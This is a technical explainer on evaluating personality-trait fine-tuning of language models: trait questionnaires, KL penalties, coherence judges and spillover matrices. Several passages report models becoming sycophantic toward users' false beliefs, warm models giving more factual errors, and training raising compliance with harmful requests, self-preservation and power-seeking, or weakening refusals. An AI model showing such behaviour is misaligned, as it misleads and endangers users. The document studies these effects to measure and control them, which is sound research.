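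Their alternative, TRAIT, has 8,000 questions that each describe a situation and offer four courses of action. It covers the Big Five and three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Lee and colleagues started with 71 statements from human questionnaires, used GPT-4 to expand them into 1,600 narrower descriptions, and wrote five situations for each description. Two of the four options fit someone high in the trait, and two fit someone low in it. One extraversion item, which *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces, asks how to approach Giana to restart a conversation. One high-extraversion option is to stride over with a big smile and a high five, and one low-extraversion option is to quietly join her.

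A model's TRAIT score for a trait is the percentage of questions on which it prefers a high option. Two psychologists labeled 200 options as high or low with 97.5% accuracy. When Lee and colleagues instructed models to be high or low in a Big Five trait, TRAIT scores moved in the instructed direction in 77.5% of cases, compared with 45% for the Big Five Inventory. But swapping the positions of the high and low options changed about a third of TRAIT answers on the Big Five questions, as did changing the prompt template. Rewording the questions changed about a quarter, roughly as many as on the Big Five Inventory. Every run in a sweep therefore needs the same wording and set of option orders.

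Damage from fine-tuning can also look like a change in traits. A model that picks at random scores about 50, because half the options indicate a high level of the trait. Lee and colleagues found that models with assistant training averaged 32.8 for extraversion and 78.3 for agreeableness. If fine-tuning left such a model unable to follow the questions, its extraversion would appear to rise by about 17 points and its agreeableness to fall by about 28. When several unrelated traits all move toward 50, damage is a more likely explanation than learning.

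TRAIT also has ceiling effects. GPT-4 scored 86 for agreeableness and a Claude model scored 87, which leaves little room for training to raise the score. Also, the Giana item has the model give advice. A cheerful, talkative assistant might still sensibly recommend the quiet approach, so its choice reflects its idea of good conduct more than its own manner.

### The probability of the trait-consistent option

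Lee and colleagues score TRAIT using the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, rather than a written answer. They average each option's probability over two arrangements of the options and count the option with the highest average as the model's choice.

Counting only the most likely option discards information that matters in a sweep. Suppose the reference model gives the two high options probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15, and the two low options 0.45 and 0.20. After light training, the high options have 0.35 and 0.15, and the low ones 0.38 and 0.12. A low option is the most likely both times, so the question adds nothing to measured uptake, even though the total probability of the high options has risen from 0.35 to 0.50. Averaging that total over all questions gives a smoother measure, which can detect differences between weakly trained models that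 would make the same choices.

Both versions assume that the letter with the highest probability is the answer the model would write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 414 opinion-survey questions and found that it often fails. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the letter differed from the written answer as much as 66% of the time, and the rate fell to 13% for the 70-billion version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. Conversational openings such as "Sure" can cause others, because then the first token isn't a letter. In one format that included a sample answer of "C", the 70-billion model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were much more varied.

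These models are old, and newer ones may follow the format better. But persona training often changes how a model opens its replies. If the friendlier study assistant begins with "Great question!", the four answer letters may together have only 1% of the probability, and the measurement is then based on answers the assistant would almost never give. A developer can check the total probability of the four letters before and after training, and compare a sample of written answers with the letters.

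### When self-description and behavior part ways

Questionnaires are useful here only if the answers match how the model behaves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested this by prompting 12 instruction-tuned models to adopt an agreeable persona and giving them the Big Five Inventory and a sycophancy test. The sycophancy test asked each model to answer a moral dilemma, presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

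Han and colleagues then calculated how well each measurement predicted whether a model had the persona. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with standardized coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 for three styles of prompt, while sycophancy was a weak one, at −0.05 to 0.32. Without personas, only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

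A model's self-description and its behavior can differ because they depend on different things the model has learned. A model can learn from text which statements an agreeable person would endorse without learning to act agreeably when a user pushes back. Conversely, training on thousands of friendly answers may change how the assistant talks to pupils without changing how it completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who...".

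However, an assistant can be agreeable without being sycophantic. The developer wants an assistant that is kind to a pupil and still insists that 7 times 8 is 56, so a gap between these two measurements could be good news. Using false agreement to measure uptake would also be a mistake, because the same errors would then count as both a benefit and a harm of training.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026), a follow-up with 11 models, tested whether broad traits were the problem. It compared Big Five questions with questions about the model's intentions in a specific task, such as whether it meant to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the task-specific questions correlated with behavior in tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, at 0.40 on average. The best Big Five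 correlations for these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Even in people, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed 0.20.

Putting the questions and the task in separate conversations removed the link between self-reports and behavior for sycophancy, which suggests that the models had mostly been staying consistent with what they had just written. Persona prompts made self-reports more stable across conversations but did not make behavior match them.

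These results are weaker evidence against using questionnaires in a sweep than they may seem. In the main comparison, Kocielnik and colleagues kept the persona constant and varied only the random seed, sampling temperature and system prompt. This tests whether small fluctuations in self-report match small fluctuations in behavior, whereas persona fine-tuning changes the weights and aims for much larger shifts. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) offers some evidence that deeper interventions affect both self-report and behavior. It adjusted internal features related to a trait, chosen with the help of TRAIT, and then tested the models in wider social scenarios. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill and perspective-taking but worsened the management of details, much as research on people would predict.

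### Steadier answers without the right personality

Fine-tuning can make questionnaire answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) used 2,467 personal essays, each labeled with whether its writer was high or low on each Big Five trait. They fine-tuned five models, from Gemma-2-2B to GPT-3.5, with supervised training. On every model except GPT-3.5, they also used two methods that learn from pairs of better and worse examples. Some versions included part of the questionnaire in the training prompts. To test accuracy, they had each model write an essay for a given profile and then answer items from the IPIP-NEO, a long Big Five questionnaire. They tested all 32 possible combinations of high and low traits.

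Rajput and colleagues first compared answers given as numbers, phrases or letters. On a five-point scale, the variance of the answers fell by about 15% to 33% after supervised fine-tuning. For instance, the variance for GPT-3.5 with numbered answers fell from 1.80 to 1.23 after training on the essays alone. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the questionnaire more reliable.

But they calculated this variance over the 32 profiles. A model that played every profile correctly would answer the same extraversion item very differently from one profile to the next, while a model that ignored the profiles would have no variance. Lower variance could therefore mean that the models had become steadier, or that they distinguished less between personalities. A separate comparison avoids this ambiguity by using one fixed profile, but it covers only GPT-3.5 and that one personality. The figures also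 leave out the 6–10% of answers that did not follow the requested format.

No model matched more than 3 of the 32 whole profiles, where guessing would average 1. Gemma-7B got 3 right before fine-tuning and 1 or 2 afterward. Guessing would produce 3 or more about 8% of the time, so the best results are little evidence of learning. The essays may have been poor training data. One student who wrote about having a blast on a night out was labeled an introvert, and none of the essays showed how a person with a given personality would answer a user's request.

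Whole-profile accuracy is a demanding test, though. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would match all five only 7.8% of the time, or about 2.5 profiles in 32. Whole-profile accuracy is also the wrong measure of uptake when training targets a single trait, because a model that learned extraversion perfectly would fail if its openness also shifted. The study's prompts described the desired personality even after fine-tuning, so its scores combine the effects of prompting and training. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning alone requires testing the model without such a description.

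### Two instruments on ten adapters

*Persona Cartography* (2026) measured Big Five training with both kinds of instrument. The researchers trained ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each trait, plus a control. Training for each began with a short "constitution", a first-person statement that the model is high or low in one trait and does not vary on the others. A larger teacher model then wrote pairs of answers, one that fit the statement and one that did not, and training made the fitting answer more probable relative to the other. Taking both answers from the teacher moved the trait more cleanly than using the model's own answer as the bad example. The final stage was supervised training on conversations in which the model reflected on its own character.

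The researchers measured self-identification with TRAIT and scored free-form answers with a judge, which they had calibrated against a human-validated panel. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of the ten adapters shifted its target trait in the intended direction on both measures, and by more than any other trait. Agreement between the two measures is better evidence of uptake than either alone, but it is less surprising than it might be because the final training stage explicitly trains the model's view of itself. Training only on friendly conversations might raise the judge score without changing the TRAIT score. The researchers applied the full set of tests only to this model and relied mainly on TRAIT for the others.

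The judge's scale ran from −4 to 4, and the untrained Llama model already scored about 2 for openness. Training could therefore raise openness by at most about 2 points but lower it by about 6. A comparison of the amplifying and suppressing adapters has to allow for this, because a one-point increase is a larger share of the available range than a one-point decrease.

Multiplying an adapter's weights by a number strengthens or weakens its effect. Across six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the target trait changed mostly steadily with this scale, and a negative scale reversed it. One training run can therefore produce models with different levels of uptake. These scaled versions take little compute to make and, like early checkpoints from a run without a KL penalty, can serve as a baseline for judging the penalty.

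Free-form scoring is also worth the effort because it can handle models that answer in unexpected formats. When the researchers tried the same pipeline on a model trained only on text from before 1930, the model answered multiple-choice questions with digits, so a scorer that looked for the letters A to D was useless. Judging free-form answers was the only method that worked without changes.

### Runs that do not learn the trait

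Hunter and colleagues tested four methods: system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised training on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. They excluded 24 of 240 runs because the target trait moved less than 0.2 logit-z in the intended direction. This is a low cutoff. If σ_B were 2, it would correspond to a rise from 50 to 60, or from 95 to just under 97. In their control runs, neutral data alone lowered one trait by 0.34 on average, so a run can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the trait it was meant to teach.

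Ten of the 72 supervised runs failed. Training for neuroticism failed in all three models. Training for agreeableness failed in both models that were already assistants, but not in the base model, which had no assistant training. Reinforcement learning raised agreeableness in the same two assistants, so they had not already reached a ceiling. Fifty demonstrations may have been too few, or too similar to what these models already wrote. Reinforcement learning also had an advantage, because the same judge supplied its reward and measured its success. Some of its gain could therefore be specific to that judge. A developer could check this by scoring the models with a different judge.

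Excluding failed runs makes sense for Hunter and colleagues' purpose, since a model that never became more cooperative can't be used to measure how cooperation affects other traits. In a sweep of λ or the retain-mix ratio, excluding them would remove part of the result, because a run in which a strong penalty prevented all learning is one end of the trade-off curve. It belongs on the plot with an uptake near zero.

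## Measuring whether capability and coherence survive

A run with near-zero uptake usually does very well on tests of old abilities, since it is still almost the reference model. Capability and coherence scores therefore mean little without the uptake score. They cover three separate things: whether the study assistant keeps its old abilities, such as long division; whether it stays coherent, giving replies that make sense and address the question; and whether it can still learn something new after training, such as a school's own marking scheme. The same training setting can do well on one of these and badly on another.

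### Old abilities

The usual tests are MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for arithmetic. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems with a single number as the answer. A program can mark both. The trained and reference models must be tested on the same questions in the same format.

A single trait adapter often lowers scores on these tests only slightly. In *Persona Cartography*, the ten Big Five adapters did little or no damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at their trained strength. The researchers then applied five adapters at once, one per trait, and multiplied each by a random scale. MMLU accuracy usually fell little when the five scales added up to about 2 or less. Above that, losses became much more likely, but they depended on which adapters were used, and the sum of the scales predicted them poorly. Larger models lost much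 less, so a scale that is safe for a large model still needs testing on a small one.

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a model a Big Five trait: prompting with examples, fine-tuning an adapter, and steering the model's internal activity while it writes. The paper measured the trait with a classifier, and capability with MMLU and GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks. The table shows the results averaged over the five traits.

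| Model and method | Trait gain (maximum 1) | MMLU change (points) | GAIA change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.69 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning | 0.74 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering | 0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompting | 0.65 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning | 0.75 | −1 | +2 |

According to the abstract, fine-tuning produces the strongest trait but lowers task performance, while prompting lowers it only a little. These averages hardly support that. Fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores about as much as prompting did in both models, and on GAIA it did worse than prompting for Gemma but better for Llama. Handa and colleagues also ran each test only once, with 350 MMLU questions and 53 GAIA questions, so a 6-point change on GAIA is about three questions.

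Steering did clearly worse on MMLU, though the researchers tried it only on the small Gemma model. Steering toward agreeableness lowered the score by 45 points. Forgetting alone is unlikely to explain this, because a model that had forgotten everything would still get about 25% by guessing. To fall 45 points to that level, the model would have had to start at 70%, which is high for a model with 2 billion parameters. The steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer, even though the researchers describe its text as coherent. Reporting the share of answers that the grading program could not parse would separate these failures from lost knowledge.

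The methods in the table also reached different levels of the trait, so their side effects are hard to compare. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) handles this better by plotting the drop in scores on MMLU and other tests against how strongly the model expresses the steered concept.

Sometimes the trait itself lowers the score. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that making a model less conscientious reduced its MMLU score and several safety scores. The model may answer carelessly because the character is careless. To check, a developer can prompt the reference model to show the same trait. If its score falls by a similar amount, damage from training is a less likely explanation, because prompting doesn't change the weights.

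### Coherence

Researchers usually have a judge model rate coherence. Kaczér and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 0 to 100 and counted anything below 50 as incoherent. They tested models trained on harmful advice or insecure code, not on personality traits.

Before training, 1.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to general questions were incoherent. Plain fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised this to 11.2%, but with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 it was only 0.5%. With 20% or 50% outside retain data added, 28–30% of the answers were incoherent, although the model learned to give bad medical advice as well as it did without the added data. When the original model had written the retain answers, the figures were 13% and 15%. The problem was much smaller in the 32-billion-parameter version, where 7–10% of answers were incoherent at every amount of outside data tested, compared with 5% after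 plain fine-tuning.

Some of the incoherence occurs even without harmful content. Training on good security advice raised the incoherence rate on general questions to 9.6%, about half the 19.4% that followed training on bad security advice. Without that control, a developer would attribute the whole increase to the harmful advice.

How incoherent answers are counted also affects the other scores. Kaczér and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, so an incoherent answer never counts as misaligned. In one run, they trained a model on insecure code while weakly steering it toward an "evil" direction, a method meant to stop training from pushing it that way. Only 0.7% of its general answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% after plain fine-tuning, but 55% were incoherent. Among coherent answers alone, the rates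 were about 1.6% and 5.0%, so the method reduced misalignment by a factor of about three, not nearly six. This is a good reason to give incoherence its own axis on the frontier.

Judges can also mistake wrong answers for incoherent ones. After the model was trained on bad security advice, the judge rated 44% of its answers to security questions as incoherent, compared with 0.2% after training on good advice. The training data had been filtered to remove obviously bad answers, so it seems unlikely that nearly half the model's imitations were gibberish. The judge probably gave low coherence scores to some clear but mistaken advice. If so, the KL penalty, which cut this figure to 3%, improved coherence less than it appears to, because part of the drop came from the model learning less of the target behavior.

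With personality traits, the judge may mistake style for incoherence. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports occasional drops in fluency for a Ministral model, for example when steering raised its neuroticism. An anxious character might well hesitate and repeat itself, and a judge could mark that as broken writing. *Persona Cartography* faced a similar problem with its model trained on text from before 1930, and told the judge not to penalize old-fashioned prose, only real breakdowns such as repetition loops, encoding errors and abandoned sentences. A persona sweep needs a rubric of this kind, preferably one tested on coherent answers in the new style.

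Some researchers treat coherence as a limit. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) increases the strength of each method as far as possible without reducing text quality, then compares how far each one moves a trait. The comparison is simple, but the result depends on where the researchers set the limit.

### Learning something new

A restraint that protects old behavior may also block harmless new behavior. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues applied each restraint while a model learned a benign task. Their results are about the training method and do not show whether a finished persona model could learn something else later.

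One task was arithmetic with altered symbols. In the first version, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of the usual 10: 4 + 2 gives 8, 8 × 2 gives 10, and 10 − 2 is still 8. Another was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5% added data |
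|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operators | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 | 35.9 |
| + and × swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| − and ÷ swapped as well | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 | 35.1 |
| All four operators rotated | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 40.9 |

The model anchored with a KL penalty scored best on ordinary arithmetic but learned nothing about the altered versions. A suite that tested only ordinary arithmetic would have ranked the KL penalty first.

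Such a complete failure is surprising at λ = 0.1, because this value gives the reference model a weight of only one eleventh in the simplified formula given earlier. The way the code averages the penalty may make it stronger than in that formula, and each score comes from a single run. But the same λ cut harmful medical advice from 52% to 36% of answers to medical questions, so the penalty clearly held back learning elsewhere.

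The KL penalty on the training data may have caused no trouble with Faroese because the task conflicts little with what the reference model already does. Kaczér and colleagues chose it as a realistic task that requires a lot of new knowledge, but the answer to each question is a phrase in the accompanying passage, so a model can often succeed by copying the right words. The altered arithmetic, by contrast, requires answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. If so, the penalty should interfere less with a friendlier tone, which most assistants can already produce on request, than with a trait that earlier training suppressed. Nobody appears to have tested this for personality traits.

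The penalty's strength mattered more in a reinforcement learning experiment. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. GSM8K accuracy therefore measured learning rather than retention, and should rise. It rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left the model less accurate than before training. Mixing in between 1% and 50% retain data gave 89–94% accuracy, with no steady decline as the amount grew.

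These are averages over three seeds on 100 questions. The three-point loss at 0.1 could easily be chance, but the losses at 0.3 and 1.0 are too large to be chance.

### Warm models that pass the benchmarks

The warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues tests an ordinary persona and shows how much a standard benchmark can miss. They trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the warmer conversations, without a KL penalty. To measure uptake, they used GPT-2, a small language model, to calculate how much more likely a text was after openings such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer.

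Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off. The researchers saved checkpoints up to the tenth pass but ran the main tests only on the second-pass models, so the study gives one point on each model's trade-off curve.

The warm models mostly matched the originals on two standard tests, MMLU and GSM8K. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU but roughly kept its score on GSM8K. A developer who ran only these two tests would have approved at least four of the five models.

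The researchers also asked open-ended questions from four sets: TriviaQA for general facts, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, MedQA for medicine, and a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They reworded the MedQA exam questions as messages about a relative, such as "My brother, a 15-year-old". The original models were wrong on 4–35% of questions, depending on the task. The warm models were wrong more often by the following amounts.

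| Questions | Increase in error rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| General facts | 4.9 |
| All four sets, no added message | 7.4 |
| User expresses deference to the model | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions is 7.4. The 11-point figure for false beliefs can overstate *sycophancy*, which here means affirming what the user believes whether or not it is correct, because the warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief. Roughly 4 of the 11 points are extra errors that appear only when the user is wrong.

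None of this looks like incoherence. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes some of the answers. When asked whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat, the warm Llama-70B said it was glad the user had "reached out", replied that many "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients", and recommended checking the label. A coherence judge would have little reason to mark this answer down.

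Several checks point to warmth as the cause. Warm answers were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length still left a 7.0-point increase in errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. According to the earlier version, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes from the first rewriting should have carried over and harmed the cold models too. Asking the original models to be warm through a system prompt produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm answers may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

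The reason the benchmark scores held is less clear. MMLU scores may have held because a warm manner has little room to affect a multiple-choice answer. But GSM8K answers are free text, and those scores held too. The researchers also sampled the open-ended answers with more randomness than the benchmark answers, so the two kinds of test differed in more than format. They do not establish which features of a task cause the loss.

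### Choosing capability tests

A benchmark such as MMLU is still useful for detecting gross damage, especially in small models. But the suite also needs questions whose answers the trait could plausibly affect. The simplest way to get them is to ask the same question in several forms. An evaluator could ask the study assistant "What is 7 times 8?" on its own, then as a pupil who thinks the answer is 54, and then as a pupil who is upset about failing a test. If the assistant fails only on the second and third forms, it can still do the multiplication, and more arithmetic in the retain data may not help.

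A test needs enough questions to detect the smallest loss that matters. At 90% accuracy, a score based on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. With all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, the margin is about 1.6 points. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, makes small losses easier to detect.

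A sweep of λ should include at least one harmless task that contradicts the reference model's habits, particularly if the penalty applies to the trait data. For the study assistant, the task could be to follow a marking scheme that gives points for something the model normally treats as an error. The developer needs only one or two runs per value of λ, because a failure like the one on altered arithmetic is obvious.

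The scores also have to stay separate. If the assistant gets a multiplication problem wrong only when a pupil suggests the wrong answer, the error should be scored as sycophancy, a change in an untargeted trait. Scoring it as lost capability too would count the same damage twice.

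## Measuring change in traits that were not targeted

Agreeableness training could change other traits besides sycophancy. The study assistant might express less confidence in its answers, or become more willing to help a pupil take revenge on a classmate, and its developer can't know in advance which traits to check. Researchers therefore score many traits after every run, whichever trait the run targeted.

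### The spillover matrix

The first step is to score the reference model on every trait in the suite, which gives the baselines. The researcher then trains one copy of the model toward trait A, scores that copy on every trait B, and subtracts the baseline for B:

S(A → B) = score on B after training on A − baseline score on B

The measured changes can be arranged in a table with one row for each trained trait and one column for each measured trait. The diagonal cells, where the trained and measured traits are the same, show uptake, and all other cells show spillover. Suppose agreeableness training moves the assistant's agreeableness from 50 to 70, its sycophancy from 20 to 32 and its certainty from 60 to 55. The agreeableness row is then +20, +12 and −5.

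Hunter and colleagues built such matrices for 24 traits, including personality traits such as neuroticism, ethical outlooks, styles of reasoning, and tendencies that matter for safety, such as power-seeking. They measured change in logit-z, the stretched scale described earlier, on three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They did not use all four elicitation methods on every model (a base model has no system prompt, for instance), so there were ten combinations of model and method, or 240 runs. Another 21 supervised runs trained models to show less of seven of the traits. After they dropped the runs that did not change the trait they targeted, 237 remained.

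In these runs, the average absolute change in untargeted traits was typically about a quarter of the uptake (median ratio 0.27). The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, both model families, and both upward and downward training. Runs with more uptake also tended to have more spillover, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.45, where 1 means the two measures put the runs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

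Part of that quarter is measurement error, because random errors up and down no longer cancel when the direction of change is ignored. Scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of about 1 on this scale, so with 100 test questions the difference between two averages has a standard error of up to about 0.14. An unchanged trait would then seem to move by about 0.11 on average. That alone gives a ratio of more than a quarter for a run with an uptake of 0.4, though it hardly matters for a run with an uptake of 3.

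Averaging over 23 traits also obscures the few individual effects a developer would most want to see. The table shows some of the largest effects of supervised training, averaged over the three models.

| Trained trait | Untargeted trait | Change (logit-z) |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
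| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |
| Honesty and humility | Narcissism | −0.59 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | −2.2 |

If the divisor in the logit-z formula were 2 for harmful compliance, a change of +0.84 would raise an answer's score from 10 out of 100 to about 38. Harmful compliance is scored on requests for help to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group. Cooperation training also lowered agreeableness and caring about the user, each by 0.52, so the models did not become more accommodating to users in general.

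Spillover from one trait to another is a poor predictor of spillover in the opposite direction. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism, as the table shows, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). Hunter and colleagues found that the correlation between the effects in the two directions was only 0.18 for supervised training, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning. If training a model to be power-hungry also raises some harmless traits, a developer therefore can't conclude that training those harmless traits would make a model power-hungry. The only reliable way to learn how agreeableness training affects other traits is to train a model for agreeableness and measure those traits.

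Forecasts are also a poor substitute for measurement. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the trait definitions and test questions but not the results, predicted the supervised matrices with a correlation of at most about 0.35. The models' predictions about themselves reached about 0.24. Giving the model a system prompt to show the trait and measuring what else changed reached 0.58. The best predictor was the results of the same supervised training on other models, at 0.71.

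### Change that appears whatever the target

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals, so if the study assistant refuses fewer harmful requests after agreeableness training, agreeableness may not be the cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) trained models on 6,000 medical questions with either correct or subtly harmful answers, the kind of data used to study emergent misalignment, not personality. Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning step by step before it answered, refused 87.1% of a set of harmful requests before training, 78.6% after training on correct advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. Its refusal rate therefore fell by 24.8 points after training on harmful advice, and by 8.5 points even when the training data had no harmful content.

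With only 35 requests in the test, the 8.5-point drop could be chance. The other drops after training on correct advice are less likely to be chance, at 31 points for the same model with its reasoning switched off and 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan therefore measures the effect of harmful advice by comparing the model trained on it with the model trained on correct advice. The two runs use the same questions, number of examples and amount of training, and differ only in the answers.

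For personality traits there is no "correct advice", so Hunter and colleagues built three data sets the same way as their trait data but aimed at "nothing in particular". They trained each model on all three. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved traits about half as much as typical spillover did. They also estimated common drift by averaging each column of the matrix over all runs that targeted another trait. The two estimates for Qwen3.5-9B differ a good deal on the three traits they single out.

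| Trait | Average over trait runs | Neutral runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Across all traits and models, the two estimates correlate at 0.46. The column average predicts spillover better than the neutral runs do. Predicting that each supervised run would change by the average of the other runs, regardless of its target trait, gives a correlation of 0.58 with the measured spillover, compared with 0.34 for predictions from the neutral runs. The column average also predicts spillover as well as prompting the model for the actual target trait does.

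Common drift in Qwen3.5-9B tended to move the model back toward its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Hunter and colleagues suggest that further fine-tuning, whatever its aim, undoes some of the character the developer instilled when turning the base model into an assistant.

The true correlation is probably somewhat lower than 0.88. A trait that starts near one end of the scale can only move inward, and adjusting for the starting level lowers the correlation to 0.72. Both quantities are also calculated by subtracting the same baseline score, so any error in that score raises their correlation. Shared error can't explain all of the correlation, because the neutral runs use the same baseline and reached only 0.43.

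Other training data may cause much less drift. When Vennemeyer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, three antisocial traits shifted only modestly, and most of the shifts at small and medium amounts of training were within the margin of error. Worked arithmetic solutions may have little bearing on character, whereas persona data consists of conversations in which every answer displays some manner.

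The model that writes those conversations can itself cause drift. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that three other models had written without instructions to show any trait. Llama's traits moved toward those of the writer, with a correlation across traits of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38, no better than chance, for a Nemotron model. However, *Persona Cartography* reports that changing the teacher model made essentially no difference to its adapters. Since the evidence is mixed, the safe course is to have the same teacher write both the trait data and the control data.

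*Persona Cartography* also shows that a supposedly neutral run can change a model's behavior. Its control adapter went through the same pipeline as the ten Big Five adapters, but with a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. One test counted how often Llama apologized when a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. The adapter that raised agreeableness increased these apologies, and the control adapter increased them almost as much. Without the control, the increase would have looked like a side effect of agreeableness. The cause is unclear. Something in the pipeline may have made the model apologetic, or the instruction not to vary may have taught it a bland, yielding manner.

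Measures of a model's internal activity have the same problem. Hunter and colleagues compared the average shifts in internal activity caused by training on each of 24 traits, and all 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly in the same direction. The common component made up about half the length of each shift. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking, even though the model behaved no worse on the related test. Harmful content then added a further shift about half as large. Such a measure can detect that a model has changed, but connecting the change to a particular trait requires a comparison with a control run.

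### Splitting the change in two

Once there is an estimate of common drift, the split is a subtraction:

trait-specific spillover = measured change − common drift

The table shows this calculation for cooperation training, using both estimates of drift. The example only illustrates the arithmetic and is not a finding about cooperation, because the measured changes are averages over three models and the drift figures are for Qwen3.5-9B alone.

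| Untargeted trait | Measured change | Minus average over trait runs | Minus neutral runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 | 0.84 − 0.56 = +0.28 | 0.84 − 0.15 = +0.69 |
| Caring about the user | −0.52 | −0.52 + 0.99 = +0.47 | −0.52 + 0.34 = −0.18 |

The estimated effect of cooperation training on compliance with harmful requests is positive against either baseline, but it is more than twice as large against the neutral runs as against the average trait. For caring about the user, the sign of the effect depends on the baseline, because cooperation training appears to reduce caring more than neutral training does but much less than training on the average trait does.

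The two columns use different baselines. Subtracting the neutral runs shows what the trait data did beyond the effect of fine-tuning itself. Subtracting the average shows how cooperation compares with the other traits in the study, so the "common" drift it removes depends on which traits the researchers chose. Hunter and colleagues class seven of their 24 traits as malevolent, and training for spitefulness or narcissism could easily make a model show less care for its user, which would shift the average.

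A matched neutral run is therefore the better choice for the study assistant. However, neutral answers may lack something that all persona data shares, such as a strong manner in every reply. The effect of that shared feature would then remain after the subtraction and be counted as an effect of agreeableness. If the budget allows a few runs on unrelated traits, reporting both remainders would show the difference.

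Another option is to train the trait in both directions. Suppose training for agreeableness raises false agreement by 12 points and training for disagreeableness lowers it by 4. If the trait's own effect is equal and opposite in the two runs, common drift is half the sum, (12 − 4) / 2 = 4 points, and the trait-specific part is half the difference, (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points. The assumption fails when a trait starts near the end of its scale. Still, a change in the same direction in both runs is a strong hint of common drift. *Persona Cartography* gives an example for Initiative, a trait found by statistical analysis of conversations. The adapters that raised and lowered Initiative both made the model less cautious about what it claimed to know.

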